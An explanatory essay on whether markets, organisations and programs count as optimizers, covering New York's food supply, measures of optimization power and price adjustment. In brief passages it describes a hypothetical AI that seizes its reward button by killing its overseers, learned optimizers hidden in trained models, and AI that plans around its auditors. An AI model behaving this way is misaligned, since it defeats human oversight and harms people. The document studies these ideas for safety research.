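# Unplanned Optimizers in Markets, Organisations and Software, and How to Recognise Them

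## The question and the ideas it needs

An unplanned optimizer is a process that pushes the world towards a particular kind of outcome that nobody designed it to produce. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many candidates, including markets, firms, the competition that determines which firms survive, search programs, and groups of interacting AI agents. Much of the disagreement among writers on the subject comes from using "optimizer", "intelligence" and "goal" to mean different things.

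### Feeding New York

About 19 billion pounds of food a year reach some 42,000 shops, restaurants, schools and other outlets in New York, according to the City of New York's *2016 New York City Food Distribution & Resiliency Study Results* (2016). Thousands of distributors supply them, none with more than a 15 per cent share, and every outlet buys from several types of distributor. The outlets keep four to five days of food in stock on average, and steady deliveries replenish it. In testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of New York City's food system* (2025), Kate MacKenzie, the city's food policy director, contrasted the food system with the roads and the water network, saying it is "not centralized in design or management". Tens of thousands of businesses and charities and millions of consumers match supply to demand while acting largely independently.

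For a long time, the city government did not know how much food New Yorkers ate or where it went, as Ryan White of the city's Economic Development Corporation admitted in Transport Topics' *Transportation for Urban Eating*. After Superstorm Sandy caused a food shortage in 2012, Mayor Michael Bloomberg ordered a study, for which officials interviewed distributors and retailers and surveyed hundreds of outlets in person.

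The nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat described this puzzle in *There Are No Absolute Principles*, available in English on Econlib, using Paris as his example. A million people would die within days if supplies stopped, Bastiat wrote, yet they sleep soundly, and each morning brings roughly what they need "without co-operative planning or mutual arrangements". He credited self-interest working through free exchange. That answer addresses what motivates the suppliers, but leaves open whether the whole arrangement is an optimizer in anything like the sense that a chess program is.

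New York's food supply is unplanned only in the sense that nobody plans the whole. Every firm in the supply chain plans its own orders and deliveries. Public policy also plays a part. In Fortune's *NYC is spending $70 million on 5 city-run grocery stores* (2026), food policy scholar Nevin Cohen writes that it has shaped where the city's supermarkets open, and which businesses can make a profit, for at least a century. In 1934 the city sold discounted milk to poor families, and it is now preparing to open five grocery stores of its own alongside nearly 1,000 existing supermarkets.

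### The terms

An *objective* is the quantity or ordering that a process pushes up, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *Search* means trying out possibilities and using the results to decide which to keep or what to try next. An *optimization process* reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some ordering and that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers have made this definition exact, and some versions yield a number, but the informal one is enough to start with. New York's food supply is an example. If lorries carried random goods to random addresses, most corner shops would have the wrong stock and much of the food would rot. Only a very small fraction of the possible arrangements would stock the shops as well as New Yorkers find them.

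An *agent* chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. An *unplanned optimizer* is an optimization process that nobody designed to pursue the outcome it produces. Its parts can still be designed. For example, people deliberately built the wholesale markets at Hunts Point in the Bronx and wrote the laws of contract and bankruptcy.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, distinguished two forms of optimization that work quite differently.

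Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard computing method. The program builds a candidate, such as one set of weights for a neural network, and scores it. It then tries others, and the candidates improve over many rounds until the program outputs one. A bad candidate wastes only computing time, because trying it does not change how good the others are and only the final output counts.

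The example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and can steer, but it flies only one path, so it cannot visit the wrong place, note the result and start again. Each turn also changes which turns it can still make. A later post with the reversed title, *Control vs Selection*, describes a selection version of the same job, in which someone has a device that can send them to any point in space and back, and tries points until one holds the target.

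The difference between selection and control affects what an observer can measure. With selection, the candidates and the scoring rule are explicit, so the observer can compare the final choice with a random draw. With control, only one path exists, so the observer has to imagine the other paths the missile might have taken, decide what an unguided missile would have done, and often guess the objective as well. Demski calls the first situation fairly objective and the second very subjective. This is a problem for anyone who studies economies, because there is only one New York and nobody can rerun a day there with the deliveries shuffled.

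Many systems do both. A chess program is a controller because it has one game to play and every move counts, but it picks each move by examining many possible moves, which is selection. Demski does not claim to have found a clean boundary. The best candidate was the distinction between processes where only the end result matters and processes where every step matters. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection, but every organism it produces lives a real life, so every step matters.

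The food supply has the same mixed character. Shopkeepers try products and drop the ones that do not sell, which looks like selection, but each trial uses real money and goods. The food supply also corrects for disruptions, in a way that resembles a thermostat more than simulated annealing. The City of New York study found that when one distributor fails, others can often fill the gap.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on trained models that search, counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. New York's food supply fails this definition because no ledger or computer in the city holds an objective for the whole supply. The definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to find dangerous search inside AI models, but it is too narrow as a general test. Demski, replying to the paper,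 objects that the definition also excludes powerful things that work more like a plant, which gets a good deal done with no apparent target written anywhere in it.

### Three questions that people run together

We can ask whether a process optimizes at all, how powerful it is, and whether it is an agent with goals. Demski's examples show why answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

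A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is a product of optimization rather than an optimizer, because it senses nothing and corrects nothing. A thermostat does optimize in a thin sense, since it detects a departure from the set temperature and acts to reverse it. Few people would call it powerful or credit it with goals in any rich sense. A plant is something like a vastly more complicated thermostat, and it achieves difficult things in a difficult environment. A guided missile may carry a simple model of where its target is and still steer by fixed formulae, with no search. Demski thinks a chess program is clearly agent-like, though agent-likeness seems to begin somewhere earlier in this series, and nobody has shown exactly where.

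Natural selection is a powerful optimization process with no mind, so a process can optimize without wanting anything. Some writers miss this when they start with the impressive things markets do and end up talking about what "the market" wants. Others correctly observe that a market has no mind, but wrongly conclude that it cannot be pushing towards anything.

There is a good case for answering yes to the first question about New York's food. The outcome is reliable, chance would not produce it, and the system recovers from many disturbances, though Sandy showed that a large enough one defeats it. The ordering must be chosen carefully, because an observer can always invent one afterwards that ranks the actual outcome first. "Food reaches people who will pay what it costs to bring it" fits the facts much better than the more obvious "Everyone eats well". The City of New York's *Food Forward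 NYC* (2021) counted nearly 1.2 million food-insecure residents in early 2020 and 1.6 million during the pandemic. Food scraps also make up as much as a fifth of the city's household and commercial waste, so Bastiat's description of Paris as getting "neither too much nor too little" does not fit New York either.

The second question cannot be answered until someone chooses a baseline. Doing better than random deliveries is easy, but doing better than a competent central planner is hard, and we cannot tell from the records of the food supply alone whether the city does. No part of the system appears to have agency, in the sense of representing a fed city as a goal and choosing actions to bring it about. The mayor's food policy office comes closest, but it published its first ten-year plan only in 2021.

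### From Wiener to Danzig

The idea that human organisations belong in the same class as machines is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the point in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). The revised edition approaches it through chess-playing machines and a proposal for a machine that would govern. Wiener worried that such machines would follow instructions too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener thought a decision machine that cannot learn would carry out instructions just as literally, while one that can learn would not necessarily decide as its owners would have.

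Wiener then extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are human. The danger he described is that people hand a decision to an organisation, ask it the wrong question and get a harmful answer. He did not argue that a corporation has purposes of its own.

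The statistician Cosma Shalizi later went further, claiming in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the "singularity", the hypothetical moment when technology escapes human prediction and control, had already happened. He said it was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. His evidence, as reprinted in The Dish's *The Singularity Has Already Happened* (2010), includes vast inhuman systems of information-processing and control, which he identified as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies.

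Quiet Babylon's 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* turned this into an argument about objectives. It begins by imagining an AI that is rewarded whenever people press a button to approve its answers. The AI behaves well until it is strong enough to kill the people and press the button itself. The essay suggests that corporations are already like this AI. Perhaps pursuing profit was, for a long time, close but not identical to improving human life, and the gap began to matter once firms had enough power to reshape the world.

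The essay states the worry very well but offers little evidence for it. The author attaches "about a million caveats", mostly about how hard it is to say whom profit-seeking has benefited. The essay also moves freely between corporations, a marketplace of firms, and capitalism as a whole, which are separate candidate optimizers. A marketplace lacks the managers and budget that a single firm has, and what it favours may ruin any given firm in it. Whether a corporation should be called "superintelligent" is a separate dispute.

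Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made the comparison most systematically in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He groups the three together because each reduces the world to a narrow kind of input and then looks for patterns in it. A failed harvest, a new tariff and a fashion for sourdough all reach a baker as one number, the price of flour. A benefits office receives ticked boxes on a form, and an image classifier receives pixels. This reduction lets all three handle more information than any single mind could, but it is also why the people they deal with feel misjudged.

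Danzig's second point is that such systems find correlations without grasping causes. Johannes Kepler found that ellipses fit the orbits of the planets but could not explain why, as Isaac Newton later did. Danzig compares what markets, the lower levels of bureaucracies and deep learning do to Kepler's work. The comparison is weakest for markets, because the buyers and sellers whose judgments make up a price often understand a great deal, even though the market itself does not. Danzig accepts that these judgments are the market's raw material.

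Danzig's paper is about intelligence, which Danzig regards as largely a matter of the observer's judgment. Its argument does not show that the three are optimizers, and Danzig does not say it does. A licensing office, for example, can match forms to rules without pushing any quantity up. Danzig makes one of the fullest arguments for treating markets as artificial intelligences, but denies that they have goals and borrows the phrase "mindless and purposeless" to describe them.

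### Why the answer matters

Danzig's point about narrow inputs explains how an optimizer can go wrong without anybody noticing. Anything left out of the input cannot influence the result. A price reflects what people are willing and able to pay, so it does not reflect the hunger of people without money. *Food Forward NYC* traces food insecurity to the high cost of food, low wages and a shortage of healthy food in poor neighbourhoods. Some parts of the city have more than 20 bodegas (small corner shops) for each full grocery store. No official or grocer chose that pattern, so it is hard to find anyone who could reverse it. People who see the food supply as a neutral fact of life will not think to ask what it favours.

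The other reason concerns AI. Danzig thinks long experience with markets and bureaucracies is a useful guide to it. Both seemed alien when they were new, then became familiar, and were later regulated as their failures exposed the values built into them. Danzig expects AI to follow a similar course. The practical advice is to manage a changing AI system as a government manages junior officials, with probation, supervision and repeated audits, since a single test before release cannot cover what the system will meet later.

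That advice is sensible, but the history behind it is less reassuring than it might seem. People can get used to something that isn't safe. The controls on markets and bureaucracies also took centuries to develop, and Danzig concedes that AI will allow much less time. Danzig was also writing about the deep learning of 2022, and the comparison to a blinkered horse doesn't fit a system that plans and carries out long tasks well. Experience with mindless processes should apply fairly well when the problem is a badly chosen objective, but much less well to a system that can model the people auditing it and plan around them.

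## What makes a process an optimizer, and how its power is measured

Informally, an optimization process reliably produces outcomes that are unlikely to arise by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) quantifies this improbability. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines optimization by whether a system still reaches the same outcome after it is disturbed. Both approaches classify a team building a house as an optimizer, but they classify a ball rolling downhill differently, along with some computer programs that almost everybody would call optimizers.

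### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, first sketched the measure in *Optimization* (2008), using a Toyota Corolla as an example. A Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle. Most arrangements that do would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. A few would be faster or safer, so the car is optimized but not optimal. The measure depends on how rare an outcome this good is among all possible outcomes.

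To calculate it, take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the ordering in question. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved, including that one. Divide by the total number of outcomes and take minus the base-two logarithm:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each additional bit of optimization power halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. An outcome in the top quarter scores two bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20. If the outcomes form a continuous range, such as positions in space, they can't be counted, so the observer has to decide how much weight to give each region.

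Suppose ten people are standing in the rain and someone has five identical umbrellas to hand out, at most one each. An umbrella is worth £10 to the first person, £9 to the second, and so on down to £1 for the tenth. There are 252 ways to choose who gets one, and we can rank them by the total value of the umbrellas to the people holding them. The best allocation gives umbrellas to the first five people and is worth £40. Only one allocation in 252 is that good, so it scores log₂ 252, or about 7.98 bits. The second best replaces the fifth person with the sixth and is worth £39. Two allocations are at least that good, so it scores log₂ 126, or about 6.98 bits. Exactly half the allocations are worth £28 or more, so one worth £28 scores one bit. The worst is worth £15 and scores zero bits, because all 252 are at least as good.

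Because the measure is logarithmic, the scores for separate achievements add up. If ten people in another town also get their best allocation, the chance of both happening at random is one in 63,504, and the combined score is 15.95 bits, twice the score for one group.

Yudkowsky meant the number as evidence, a measure of how surprised we should be by the outcome if no optimization process were at work. That reasoning fails if we choose the ordering after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has odds of about one in a billion, and anyone can claim afterwards that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. To address this, Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the process favours and some to infer how powerful it is, then requiring those two conclusions to predict further outcomes better than we could without them.

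A coin that always lands heads fails this requirement, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much as "it wants to land heads" and is simpler. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue meets it, because an opponent can foresee that it will win without being able to foresee its moves. On a billiard table, an observer can predict each collision but can't work out where the balls will stop without following all of them.

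Yudkowsky also preferred the phrase "optimization process" to "optimizer", partly because it covers natural selection and partly because many achievements have no single author. Building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science as well as engineers.

### What the bits leave out

The formula uses only the ranking, so the sizes of the gaps make no difference. In the umbrella example, moving from £39 to £40 adds one bit, and so does moving from £15 to £28. If the sixth person valued an umbrella at £5.99, the second-best allocation would fall short of the best by a penny and still score one bit less. If instead each of the first five people valued an umbrella at £1,000 more, the second-best allocation would fall short by £1,001, and both scores would stay the same.

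Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the number of bits measures how hard a solution would be to find, but not how good it is. He wrote that an AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

One reply to Armstrong was that the fault in such a case lies with the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 per cent of the possible value, another hundred bits can add little. That is a fair defence of bits as a measure of how selective a process is, but they still don't measure how much difference the process makes. The second-best umbrella allocation is one bit short of the best, yet it captures 97.5 per cent of the available value, so the missing bit makes little difference to the people in the rain.

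The score also depends on which outcomes we list. Suppose ten more people are watching from indoors and have no use for an umbrella. Nothing has changed for the people outside, but there are now 15,504 ways to choose five people out of twenty, and the same best allocation scores 13.92 bits. It's obvious that we should leave out the onlookers here, but it's less clear which outcomes to list for New York's food supply. Most conceivable deliveries are absurd, such as fresh fish for a hardware shop, so if we include them all, almost any working arrangement gets an enormous score.

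A single result also can't separate skill from luck. Somebody who draws names from a hat will hit the best allocation once in 252 tries, on average, and will score 7.98 bits when they do. Random draws average about 1.3 bits, so even a process with no skill scores above zero. Repeating the test helps a lot, because the chance of hitting the best allocation by luck three days running is one in 16 million.

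A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that an unlikely outcome can be evidence against an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. We therefore have to consider how likely the outcome would be with an optimizer as well as without one.

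Measuring optimization in bits also leaves out effort. A program that tries every possibility gets the highest score if it has time to finish. Another reply to Armstrong compared subtraction with a notoriously hard kind of logic problem, in which a program must find the true-or-false settings that make a long formula true. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess succeeds equally often at both, a correct answer to either earns the same number of bits, even though only the logic problem needs a sophisticated program. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing by the resources used, and kept the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization. By that standard, evolution is powerful but unintelligent, because it produced the butterfly, which engineers could not, but took billions of years and a planet of organisms to do it.

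### Choosing a default

Later measures mostly replace the list of outcomes with a default, meaning a probability for each outcome if the process had not acted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) sets out a version in which the score is minus the base-two logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well. A score of two bits means that an outcome at least this good would have happened a quarter of the time anyway. If the default makes every outcome equally likely, the score equals Yudkowsky's. Otherwise, the default can remove some of the arbitrariness. For example, if umbrellas never go to people indoors by default, the onlookers add nothing to the score.

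Using a default can also make the score less sensible. Suppose we are certain that without trading the umbrellas would stay where they are, in an allocation worth £39. An allocation worth £40 then had no chance of arising by default, so the formula gives an infinite score for a gain of one pound. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair, who leads research on the theory of agents, gets a more sensible figure by subtracting the score of the starting state from the score of the final state, which gives the trade exactly one bit. A companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), also subtracts the average change from a range of other starting points, in case the system tends to improve without help.

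The default against which optimization is measured depends on what the observer knows. Altair imagines sending probes to a planet covered in fog, where they land far apart and then roll into clusters. This would astonish someone who expected flat ground, but not someone who knew that the planet had craters. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic objected that somebody who knew everything would never be surprised, and so would never find an optimizer. Altair replied that the bits measure optimization but do not define it. A system optimizes if its state moves up an ordering, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

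Another critic in the same discussion thought that finding the right default was nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the default must reflect this for the score to mean anything. Similarly, without a market the umbrellas might go to random people, to whoever arrived first or to the strongest, and the market's score depends on which of these is the default.

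*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also considers ways to put the size of the gains back into the measure. One proposal measures each outcome's value relative to the worst outcome, then bases the score on the share of the default expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the default is a random draw, the best umbrella allocation scores 6.98 bits and the second best 6.01, so a difference of one pound still changes the score by almost a whole bit. The post rejects the proposal because the score also depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome cannot happen. Adding an imaginary allocation worth minus a million pounds, with zero probability, raises the best allocation's score to 7.98 bits.

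John Wentworth, another theorist of agents, showed how to translate values into probabilities, so that raising the expected value becomes the same task as shortening a description. This gives an answer in bits, but counting the umbrellas' value in pence instead of pounds makes the difference in bits between two allocations a hundred times larger.

These repairs keep failing for a mathematical reason. Suppose we want a measure that varies continuously, does not depend on the choice of units, is zero when the expected value has not changed, rises whenever the expected value rises, and averages in the usual way over uncertain outcomes. The only measures with all these properties are shifted and rescaled versions of expected value.

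Ranking outcomes without assigning them values creates its own problem, which *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains. Suppose one process produces the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another produces a mixture of the second and fourth best. The ranking alone does not show which process did better. Almost everything in an economy involves chance, so this problem will come up constantly. An observer must also decide when to measure the outcome, since a process may let things get worse for a while in order to improve them later.

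Altair still thinks that a ranking is enough to define optimization, and that numerical values belong to the narrower subject of agents. An agent has to choose between gambles, which requires some idea of how much better one outcome is than another. Natural selection does not choose between gambles. Altair also avoids calling the ranking a "preference", because that word suggests a mind. This makes the framework suitable for a market, but the plain value of the outcome is usually more informative than the bits for judging how well a market performs.

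### Systems that return to their targets

Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from any of a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The large set is the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimising (*x*² − 2)². It starts with a guess of *x* = 1, calculates the slope there, and moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope's size. The slope at 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero, when the guess is very close to 1.41421.

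Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software can't recover from such a change. If someone overwrites a variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return nonsense.

The basin is narrower than Flint describes, since it does not include every number the computer can store. With steps of this size, a guess of 100 would overshoot to about −3,900 and then diverge, while a guess of −1 would settle on the negative root. The definition still holds, because Flint accepts that every basin has limits.

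The other main example is a group of builders in a sealed chamber with food, tools, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes some of the walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. The basin contains all the arrangements with capable builders and usable materials, and the target states are those with a house that matches the blueprint. If the builders die or the timber burns, the system has left its basin and will not return. A satellite is not an optimizer, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a push. Billiard balls are not one either, since moving one during a shot changes where they all stop.

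Flint studies the builders and the house together, without first asking which part is the optimizer. This approach is useful for studying an economy, where buyers, sellers and goods all affect one another.

*Robustness* is one of three respects in which optimizing systems differ. It is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. If someone moved a self-driving car to another street, it would still reach its destination, but changing a few critical cells in its computer's memory would stop it. Altair doubts that robustness can be a single number, pointing out in *The optimization toolbox* that moving a particle and speeding it up are changes in different units, with no obvious way to convert between them.

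*Duality* is how far we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. We can easily separate a robot from the vase it moves, but we can't do this with a tree, which will grow back towards its full size after losing a branch or even its whole trunk. We can't single out the tree's DNA as the optimizer, because every cell has a copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree.

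A system is *retargetable* if a tiny change would send it just as reliably towards a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells can make it carry the vase to another room, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll anywhere but the bottom. A tree is somewhere in between, because giving it differently shaped leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. Flint suggests that something like agency may begin with systems that people can redirect towards their own goals without making the systems less robust.

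New York's food supply resembles the tree more than the robot. It can recover after losing a part, and it is hard to identify which part feeds the city. It is probably easier to retarget than a tree, since a change in the law can alter what thousands of firms do at once.

### A bottle cap, a liver, a ball and a solver

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used a bottle cap as one of two examples to challenge definitions that depend only on results. If each water molecule were placed at random in the room, it is extremely unlikely that all of them would be in the bottle, so counting bits alone makes the cap a very powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky can exclude the cap with the rule about simpler descriptions, because "a rigid object that fits the bottle" predicts everything it does. Filan was uneasy about this because it would mean that a complicated program stopped being an optimizer as soon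 as somebody had the source code and could predict its behaviour mechanically.

Flint excludes the cap because the basin is no larger than the target. The cap only keeps in water that is already inside, so the system doesn't move towards the target from any state outside it.

Filan's other example is the human liver, which is too complicated to dismiss with a short description. A person whose liver fails will soon stop earning money, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do to make its owner richer. Judged by its results, the liver seems to be optimizing its owner's bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, since the person will overcome many obstacles to earn money. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the optimizer, because optimizing involves the whole system, just as orbiting involves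 both the planet and the star.

That reply is less satisfying if we want to change what the system does and need to know where to start. Altair suggests locating an optimizer by altering parts of the system and seeing which alterations stop the optimization. A person's liver would pass that test, because the person can't pursue any goal without it, and so would their air supply. Retargetability, meaning whether changing a part can direct the system toward a different goal, looks like a better guide. New beliefs might make the person work just as hard for some other goal, but no change to their liver will do that.

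Flint and Yudkowsky classify the ball in the valley differently. Flint counts it as a weak optimizing system, because the ball will reach the bottom even if someone moves or pushes it on the way. It is not very robust, since a ball reshaped into a cube would stay where it was. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can withstand far more disturbances, because the robot can, for example, lift the ball over a fence. But the system can also fail in new ways, since one altered bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point. Flint sees a continuous scale from the ball alone to the ball with a robot. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the ball alone is not an optimizer, because gravity explains where it goes without reference to a target.

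The research group Dovetail, which studies the mathematics of agents, agrees with Flint on this. Its page *Defining optimization* accepts that anything that settles into a stable state is an optimizer, though it grants that the simplest cases are boring and that agents are the interesting ones. Under this definition, showing that a market returns to the same state after a shock shows only that it optimizes at least as much as a ball in a valley.

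Wentworth's counterexample to Flint's definition is a program that most people would call an optimizer. It takes a function, works out algebraically where the slope is zero, and prints the answer. Given (*x* − 3)², it finds that the slope is 2(*x* − 3), which is zero when *x* is 3. It does this without making guesses and improving them. The program gets a perfect score on Yudkowsky's count, but it doesn't meet Flint's definition, because if someone corrupts a number halfway through the calculation, it carries the error through to the end.

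Flint conceded that this departs from the ordinary meaning of "optimization", but said that in practice software solves even fairly simple equations by repeated correction, and that self-correcting processes are the ones that most need explaining. Wentworth objected that a one-step solver clearly optimizes in some sense that a random program does not, and that optimization problems are stated without reference to time. Another participant tried to count the solver as an optimizer by treating the memory cell that holds its answer as the system, since that cell can start with any number in it and always ends with the right one. Wentworth replied that this would make every program with an output an optimizer.

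Both definitions are useful, as the umbrella example shows. An official who knew everybody's valuations could calculate the best allocation in one step, while a market might reach the same allocation through a series of trades. Both methods deliver £40, and Yudkowsky's measure rightly gives them the same score. Flint's definition distinguishes them by what would happen if a gust of wind then scattered the umbrellas among the crowd. Further trading could restore the best allocation, but the official's finished calculation would not.

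### Behaviour and inner workings

Yudkowsky and Flint both judge a process by what it does, but Filan wanted a definition based on its inner workings. His bottle cap example came from the worry that engineers might unknowingly train a program that had itself become an optimizer. The definition he wanted could, ideally, let them find out by examining the program before they ran it.

Behaviour alone cannot reveal how a result came about. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of *x* + *x* and 2*x*, which always produce the same number by different operations. Many sorting methods likewise produce the same sorted list. The difference matters because we only see a system in some situations, and its inner workings determine what happens in the rest. Suppose a clerk hands out the umbrellas from a list of names that somebody prepared this morning after asking what everyone would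 pay. The result is £40, just as an auction might achieve. The list will not work tomorrow, when different people are in the rain, but an auction still will.

Watching for more days would expose a short list, but someone could write a longer one. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair addresses this difficulty by asking when success across many environments implies that a system has the structure of an agent. Altair's working idea of that structure has three parts: a model of the world, a way of proposing actions and predicting their results, and a representation of what the agent values.

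A giant look-up table could perform as well as any agent while having none of these parts. But it would need a row for every possible sequence of observations, so its length would grow exponentially with time, and a limit on length would rule it out. The environments must also vary enough that a simple rule can't succeed in all of them. Keeping to the left-hand wall, for example, gets anyone out of any maze without loops and takes no understanding of mazes. The hoped-for theorem would use a program's size, running time and performance to give the least amount of agent structure the program must contain. Altair says this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", still lack definitions.

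Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that it would be useful to know whether reliable success implies agent structure, whichever the answer is. If it does, people could learn something about a system's insides by watching what it does. If it does not, there can be systems that perform well in a wide range of conditions without being agents, and they might be safer to build. A market would not settle the question because its traders are agents, even though the market itself looks like a non-agent, since nobody can point to a place in it that holds its values.

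Dovetail regards the definition of optimization as unfinished. *Defining optimization* reports that no formal definition has won acceptance, although researchers often feel they know an optimizing system when they see one. Besides the bottle cap and the boring cases, it mentions targets invented after the fact, which the group considers a minor problem that a good definition should still resolve. Some systems, given enough time, wander through practically all the states open to them. They can still contain what looks like optimization for a while, which suggests that optimization can be temporary.

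The group would also like practical methods for detecting optimization, which may have to rely on approximations even if someone finds the right definition. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to treat the group's statements about agents and optimization as opinions, because the field has very few claims that most of its researchers would accept without changes. Agents have no agreed formal definition either. *Defining agents* treats detecting optimization as a way to start on that problem, since any successful agent must also be an optimizer.

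## Markets: how prices search for an allocation

*Price adjustment*, or tâtonnement, is the classic account of how trading might find the best allocation of the umbrellas. The economist Léon Walras proposed it in 1874. The price of a good rises when buyers want more of it than there is and falls when they want less, until supply equals demand. In some markets this is the same kind of procedure as Flint's program for finding the square root of two.

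### Price adjustment as a walk downhill

Suppose two buyers have £10 each, and a seller has one sack of flour and one sack of rice and will sell any fraction of either. The first buyer always spends £7 on flour and £3 on rice, whatever they cost, and the second spends £2 and £8. Together they spend £9 on flour and £11 on rice, so supply equals demand when a sack of flour costs £9 and a sack of rice costs £11.

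An auctioneer who doesn't know how the buyers divide their money starts both prices at £10. At those prices the buyers ask for 0.9 sacks of flour and 1.1 sacks of rice. For each good, the auctioneer multiplies the excess demand (the amount wanted minus the amount for sale) by a step of 5 and adds the result to the price. Flour falls to £9.50 and rice rises to £10.50. The buyers respond to the new prices, and the auctioneer repeats the calculation.

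| Round | Price of flour | Flour wanted | Price of rice | Rice wanted | Height above the lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £10.00 | 0.900 | £10.00 | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | £9.50 | 0.947 | £10.50 | 1.048 | 0.025 |
| 2 | £9.24 | 0.974 | £10.74 | 1.024 | 0.006 |
| 3 | £9.11 | 0.988 | £10.86 | 1.013 | 0.002 |

The last column comes from a function that nobody in the market needs to know. If flour costs *p* and rice costs *q*, it is

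*p* + *q* − 9 ln *p* − 11 ln *q*

This function is lowest when *p* is 9 and *q* is 11. Its slope with respect to *p* is 1 − 9/*p*, the supply of flour minus the demand for it. Raising a price in proportion to excess demand is therefore a step downhill, and each round removes about three-quarters of the remaining height above the minimum. The same match between slope and excess demand holds in a broad class of markets, as Avigdor-Elgrabli, Rabani and Yadgar explain in *Convergence of Tâtonnement in Fisher Markets* (2015).

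Suppose the prices have settled and someone raises flour to £12 by mistake. The buyers want only three-quarters of a sack, so the next price is £10.75, followed by £9.94, £9.47 and £9.22. Rice stays at £11 throughout, because these buyers spend the same on rice whatever flour costs. With a step of 5, flour returns to £9 from any starting price above zero, so the market meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system. With a step of 20, the price of flour overshoots £9 by more and more until it keeps jumping between about £6.84 and £13.16.

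### What this market maximises

At the final prices, the first buyer gets 78 per cent of the flour and 27 per cent of the rice, and the second gets the rest. This allocation solves a problem that Eisenberg and Gale formulated, which is to make the following sum as large as possible:

budget₁ × log(utility₁) + budget₂ × log(utility₂) + …

Utility measures how much a buyer benefits from their goods. The first buyer's utility is (share of flour)^0.7 × (share of rice)^0.3, and the second buyer's exponents are 0.2 and 0.8. Finding the right prices and finding the best allocation are two forms of the same problem, so an auctioneer who looks only at excess demand ends up solving both.

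The budgets act as weights in the sum. If the first buyer's money doubles to £20 and nothing else changes, the prices become £16 for the flour and £14 for the rice. The second buyer's share of the flour drops from 22 to 12.5 per cent, and their share of the rice from 73 to 57 per cent. In this objective, a 1 per cent improvement for someone with £20 counts about as much as a 2 per cent improvement for someone with £10. A person with no money has no weight, so New York's food supply could score well on this objective despite the city's food insecurity.

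### When prices do not settle

The auctioneer can easily find the right prices when buyers spend fixed shares of their money on each good. In a *linear* market, however, each buyer spends all their money on whichever goods offer the most value per pound, so a tiny change in price can shift all demand from one good to another. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2024) gives an example with one buyer, who has a budget of 1 and values two goods equally. Both goods should cost 0.5. Suppose the first costs 0.50, the second costs 0.51 and the step is 0.01. The buyer wants two units of the first good and none of the second, so the prices swap. The buyer then wants only the second good, so the prices swap back, and the cycle repeats for ever.

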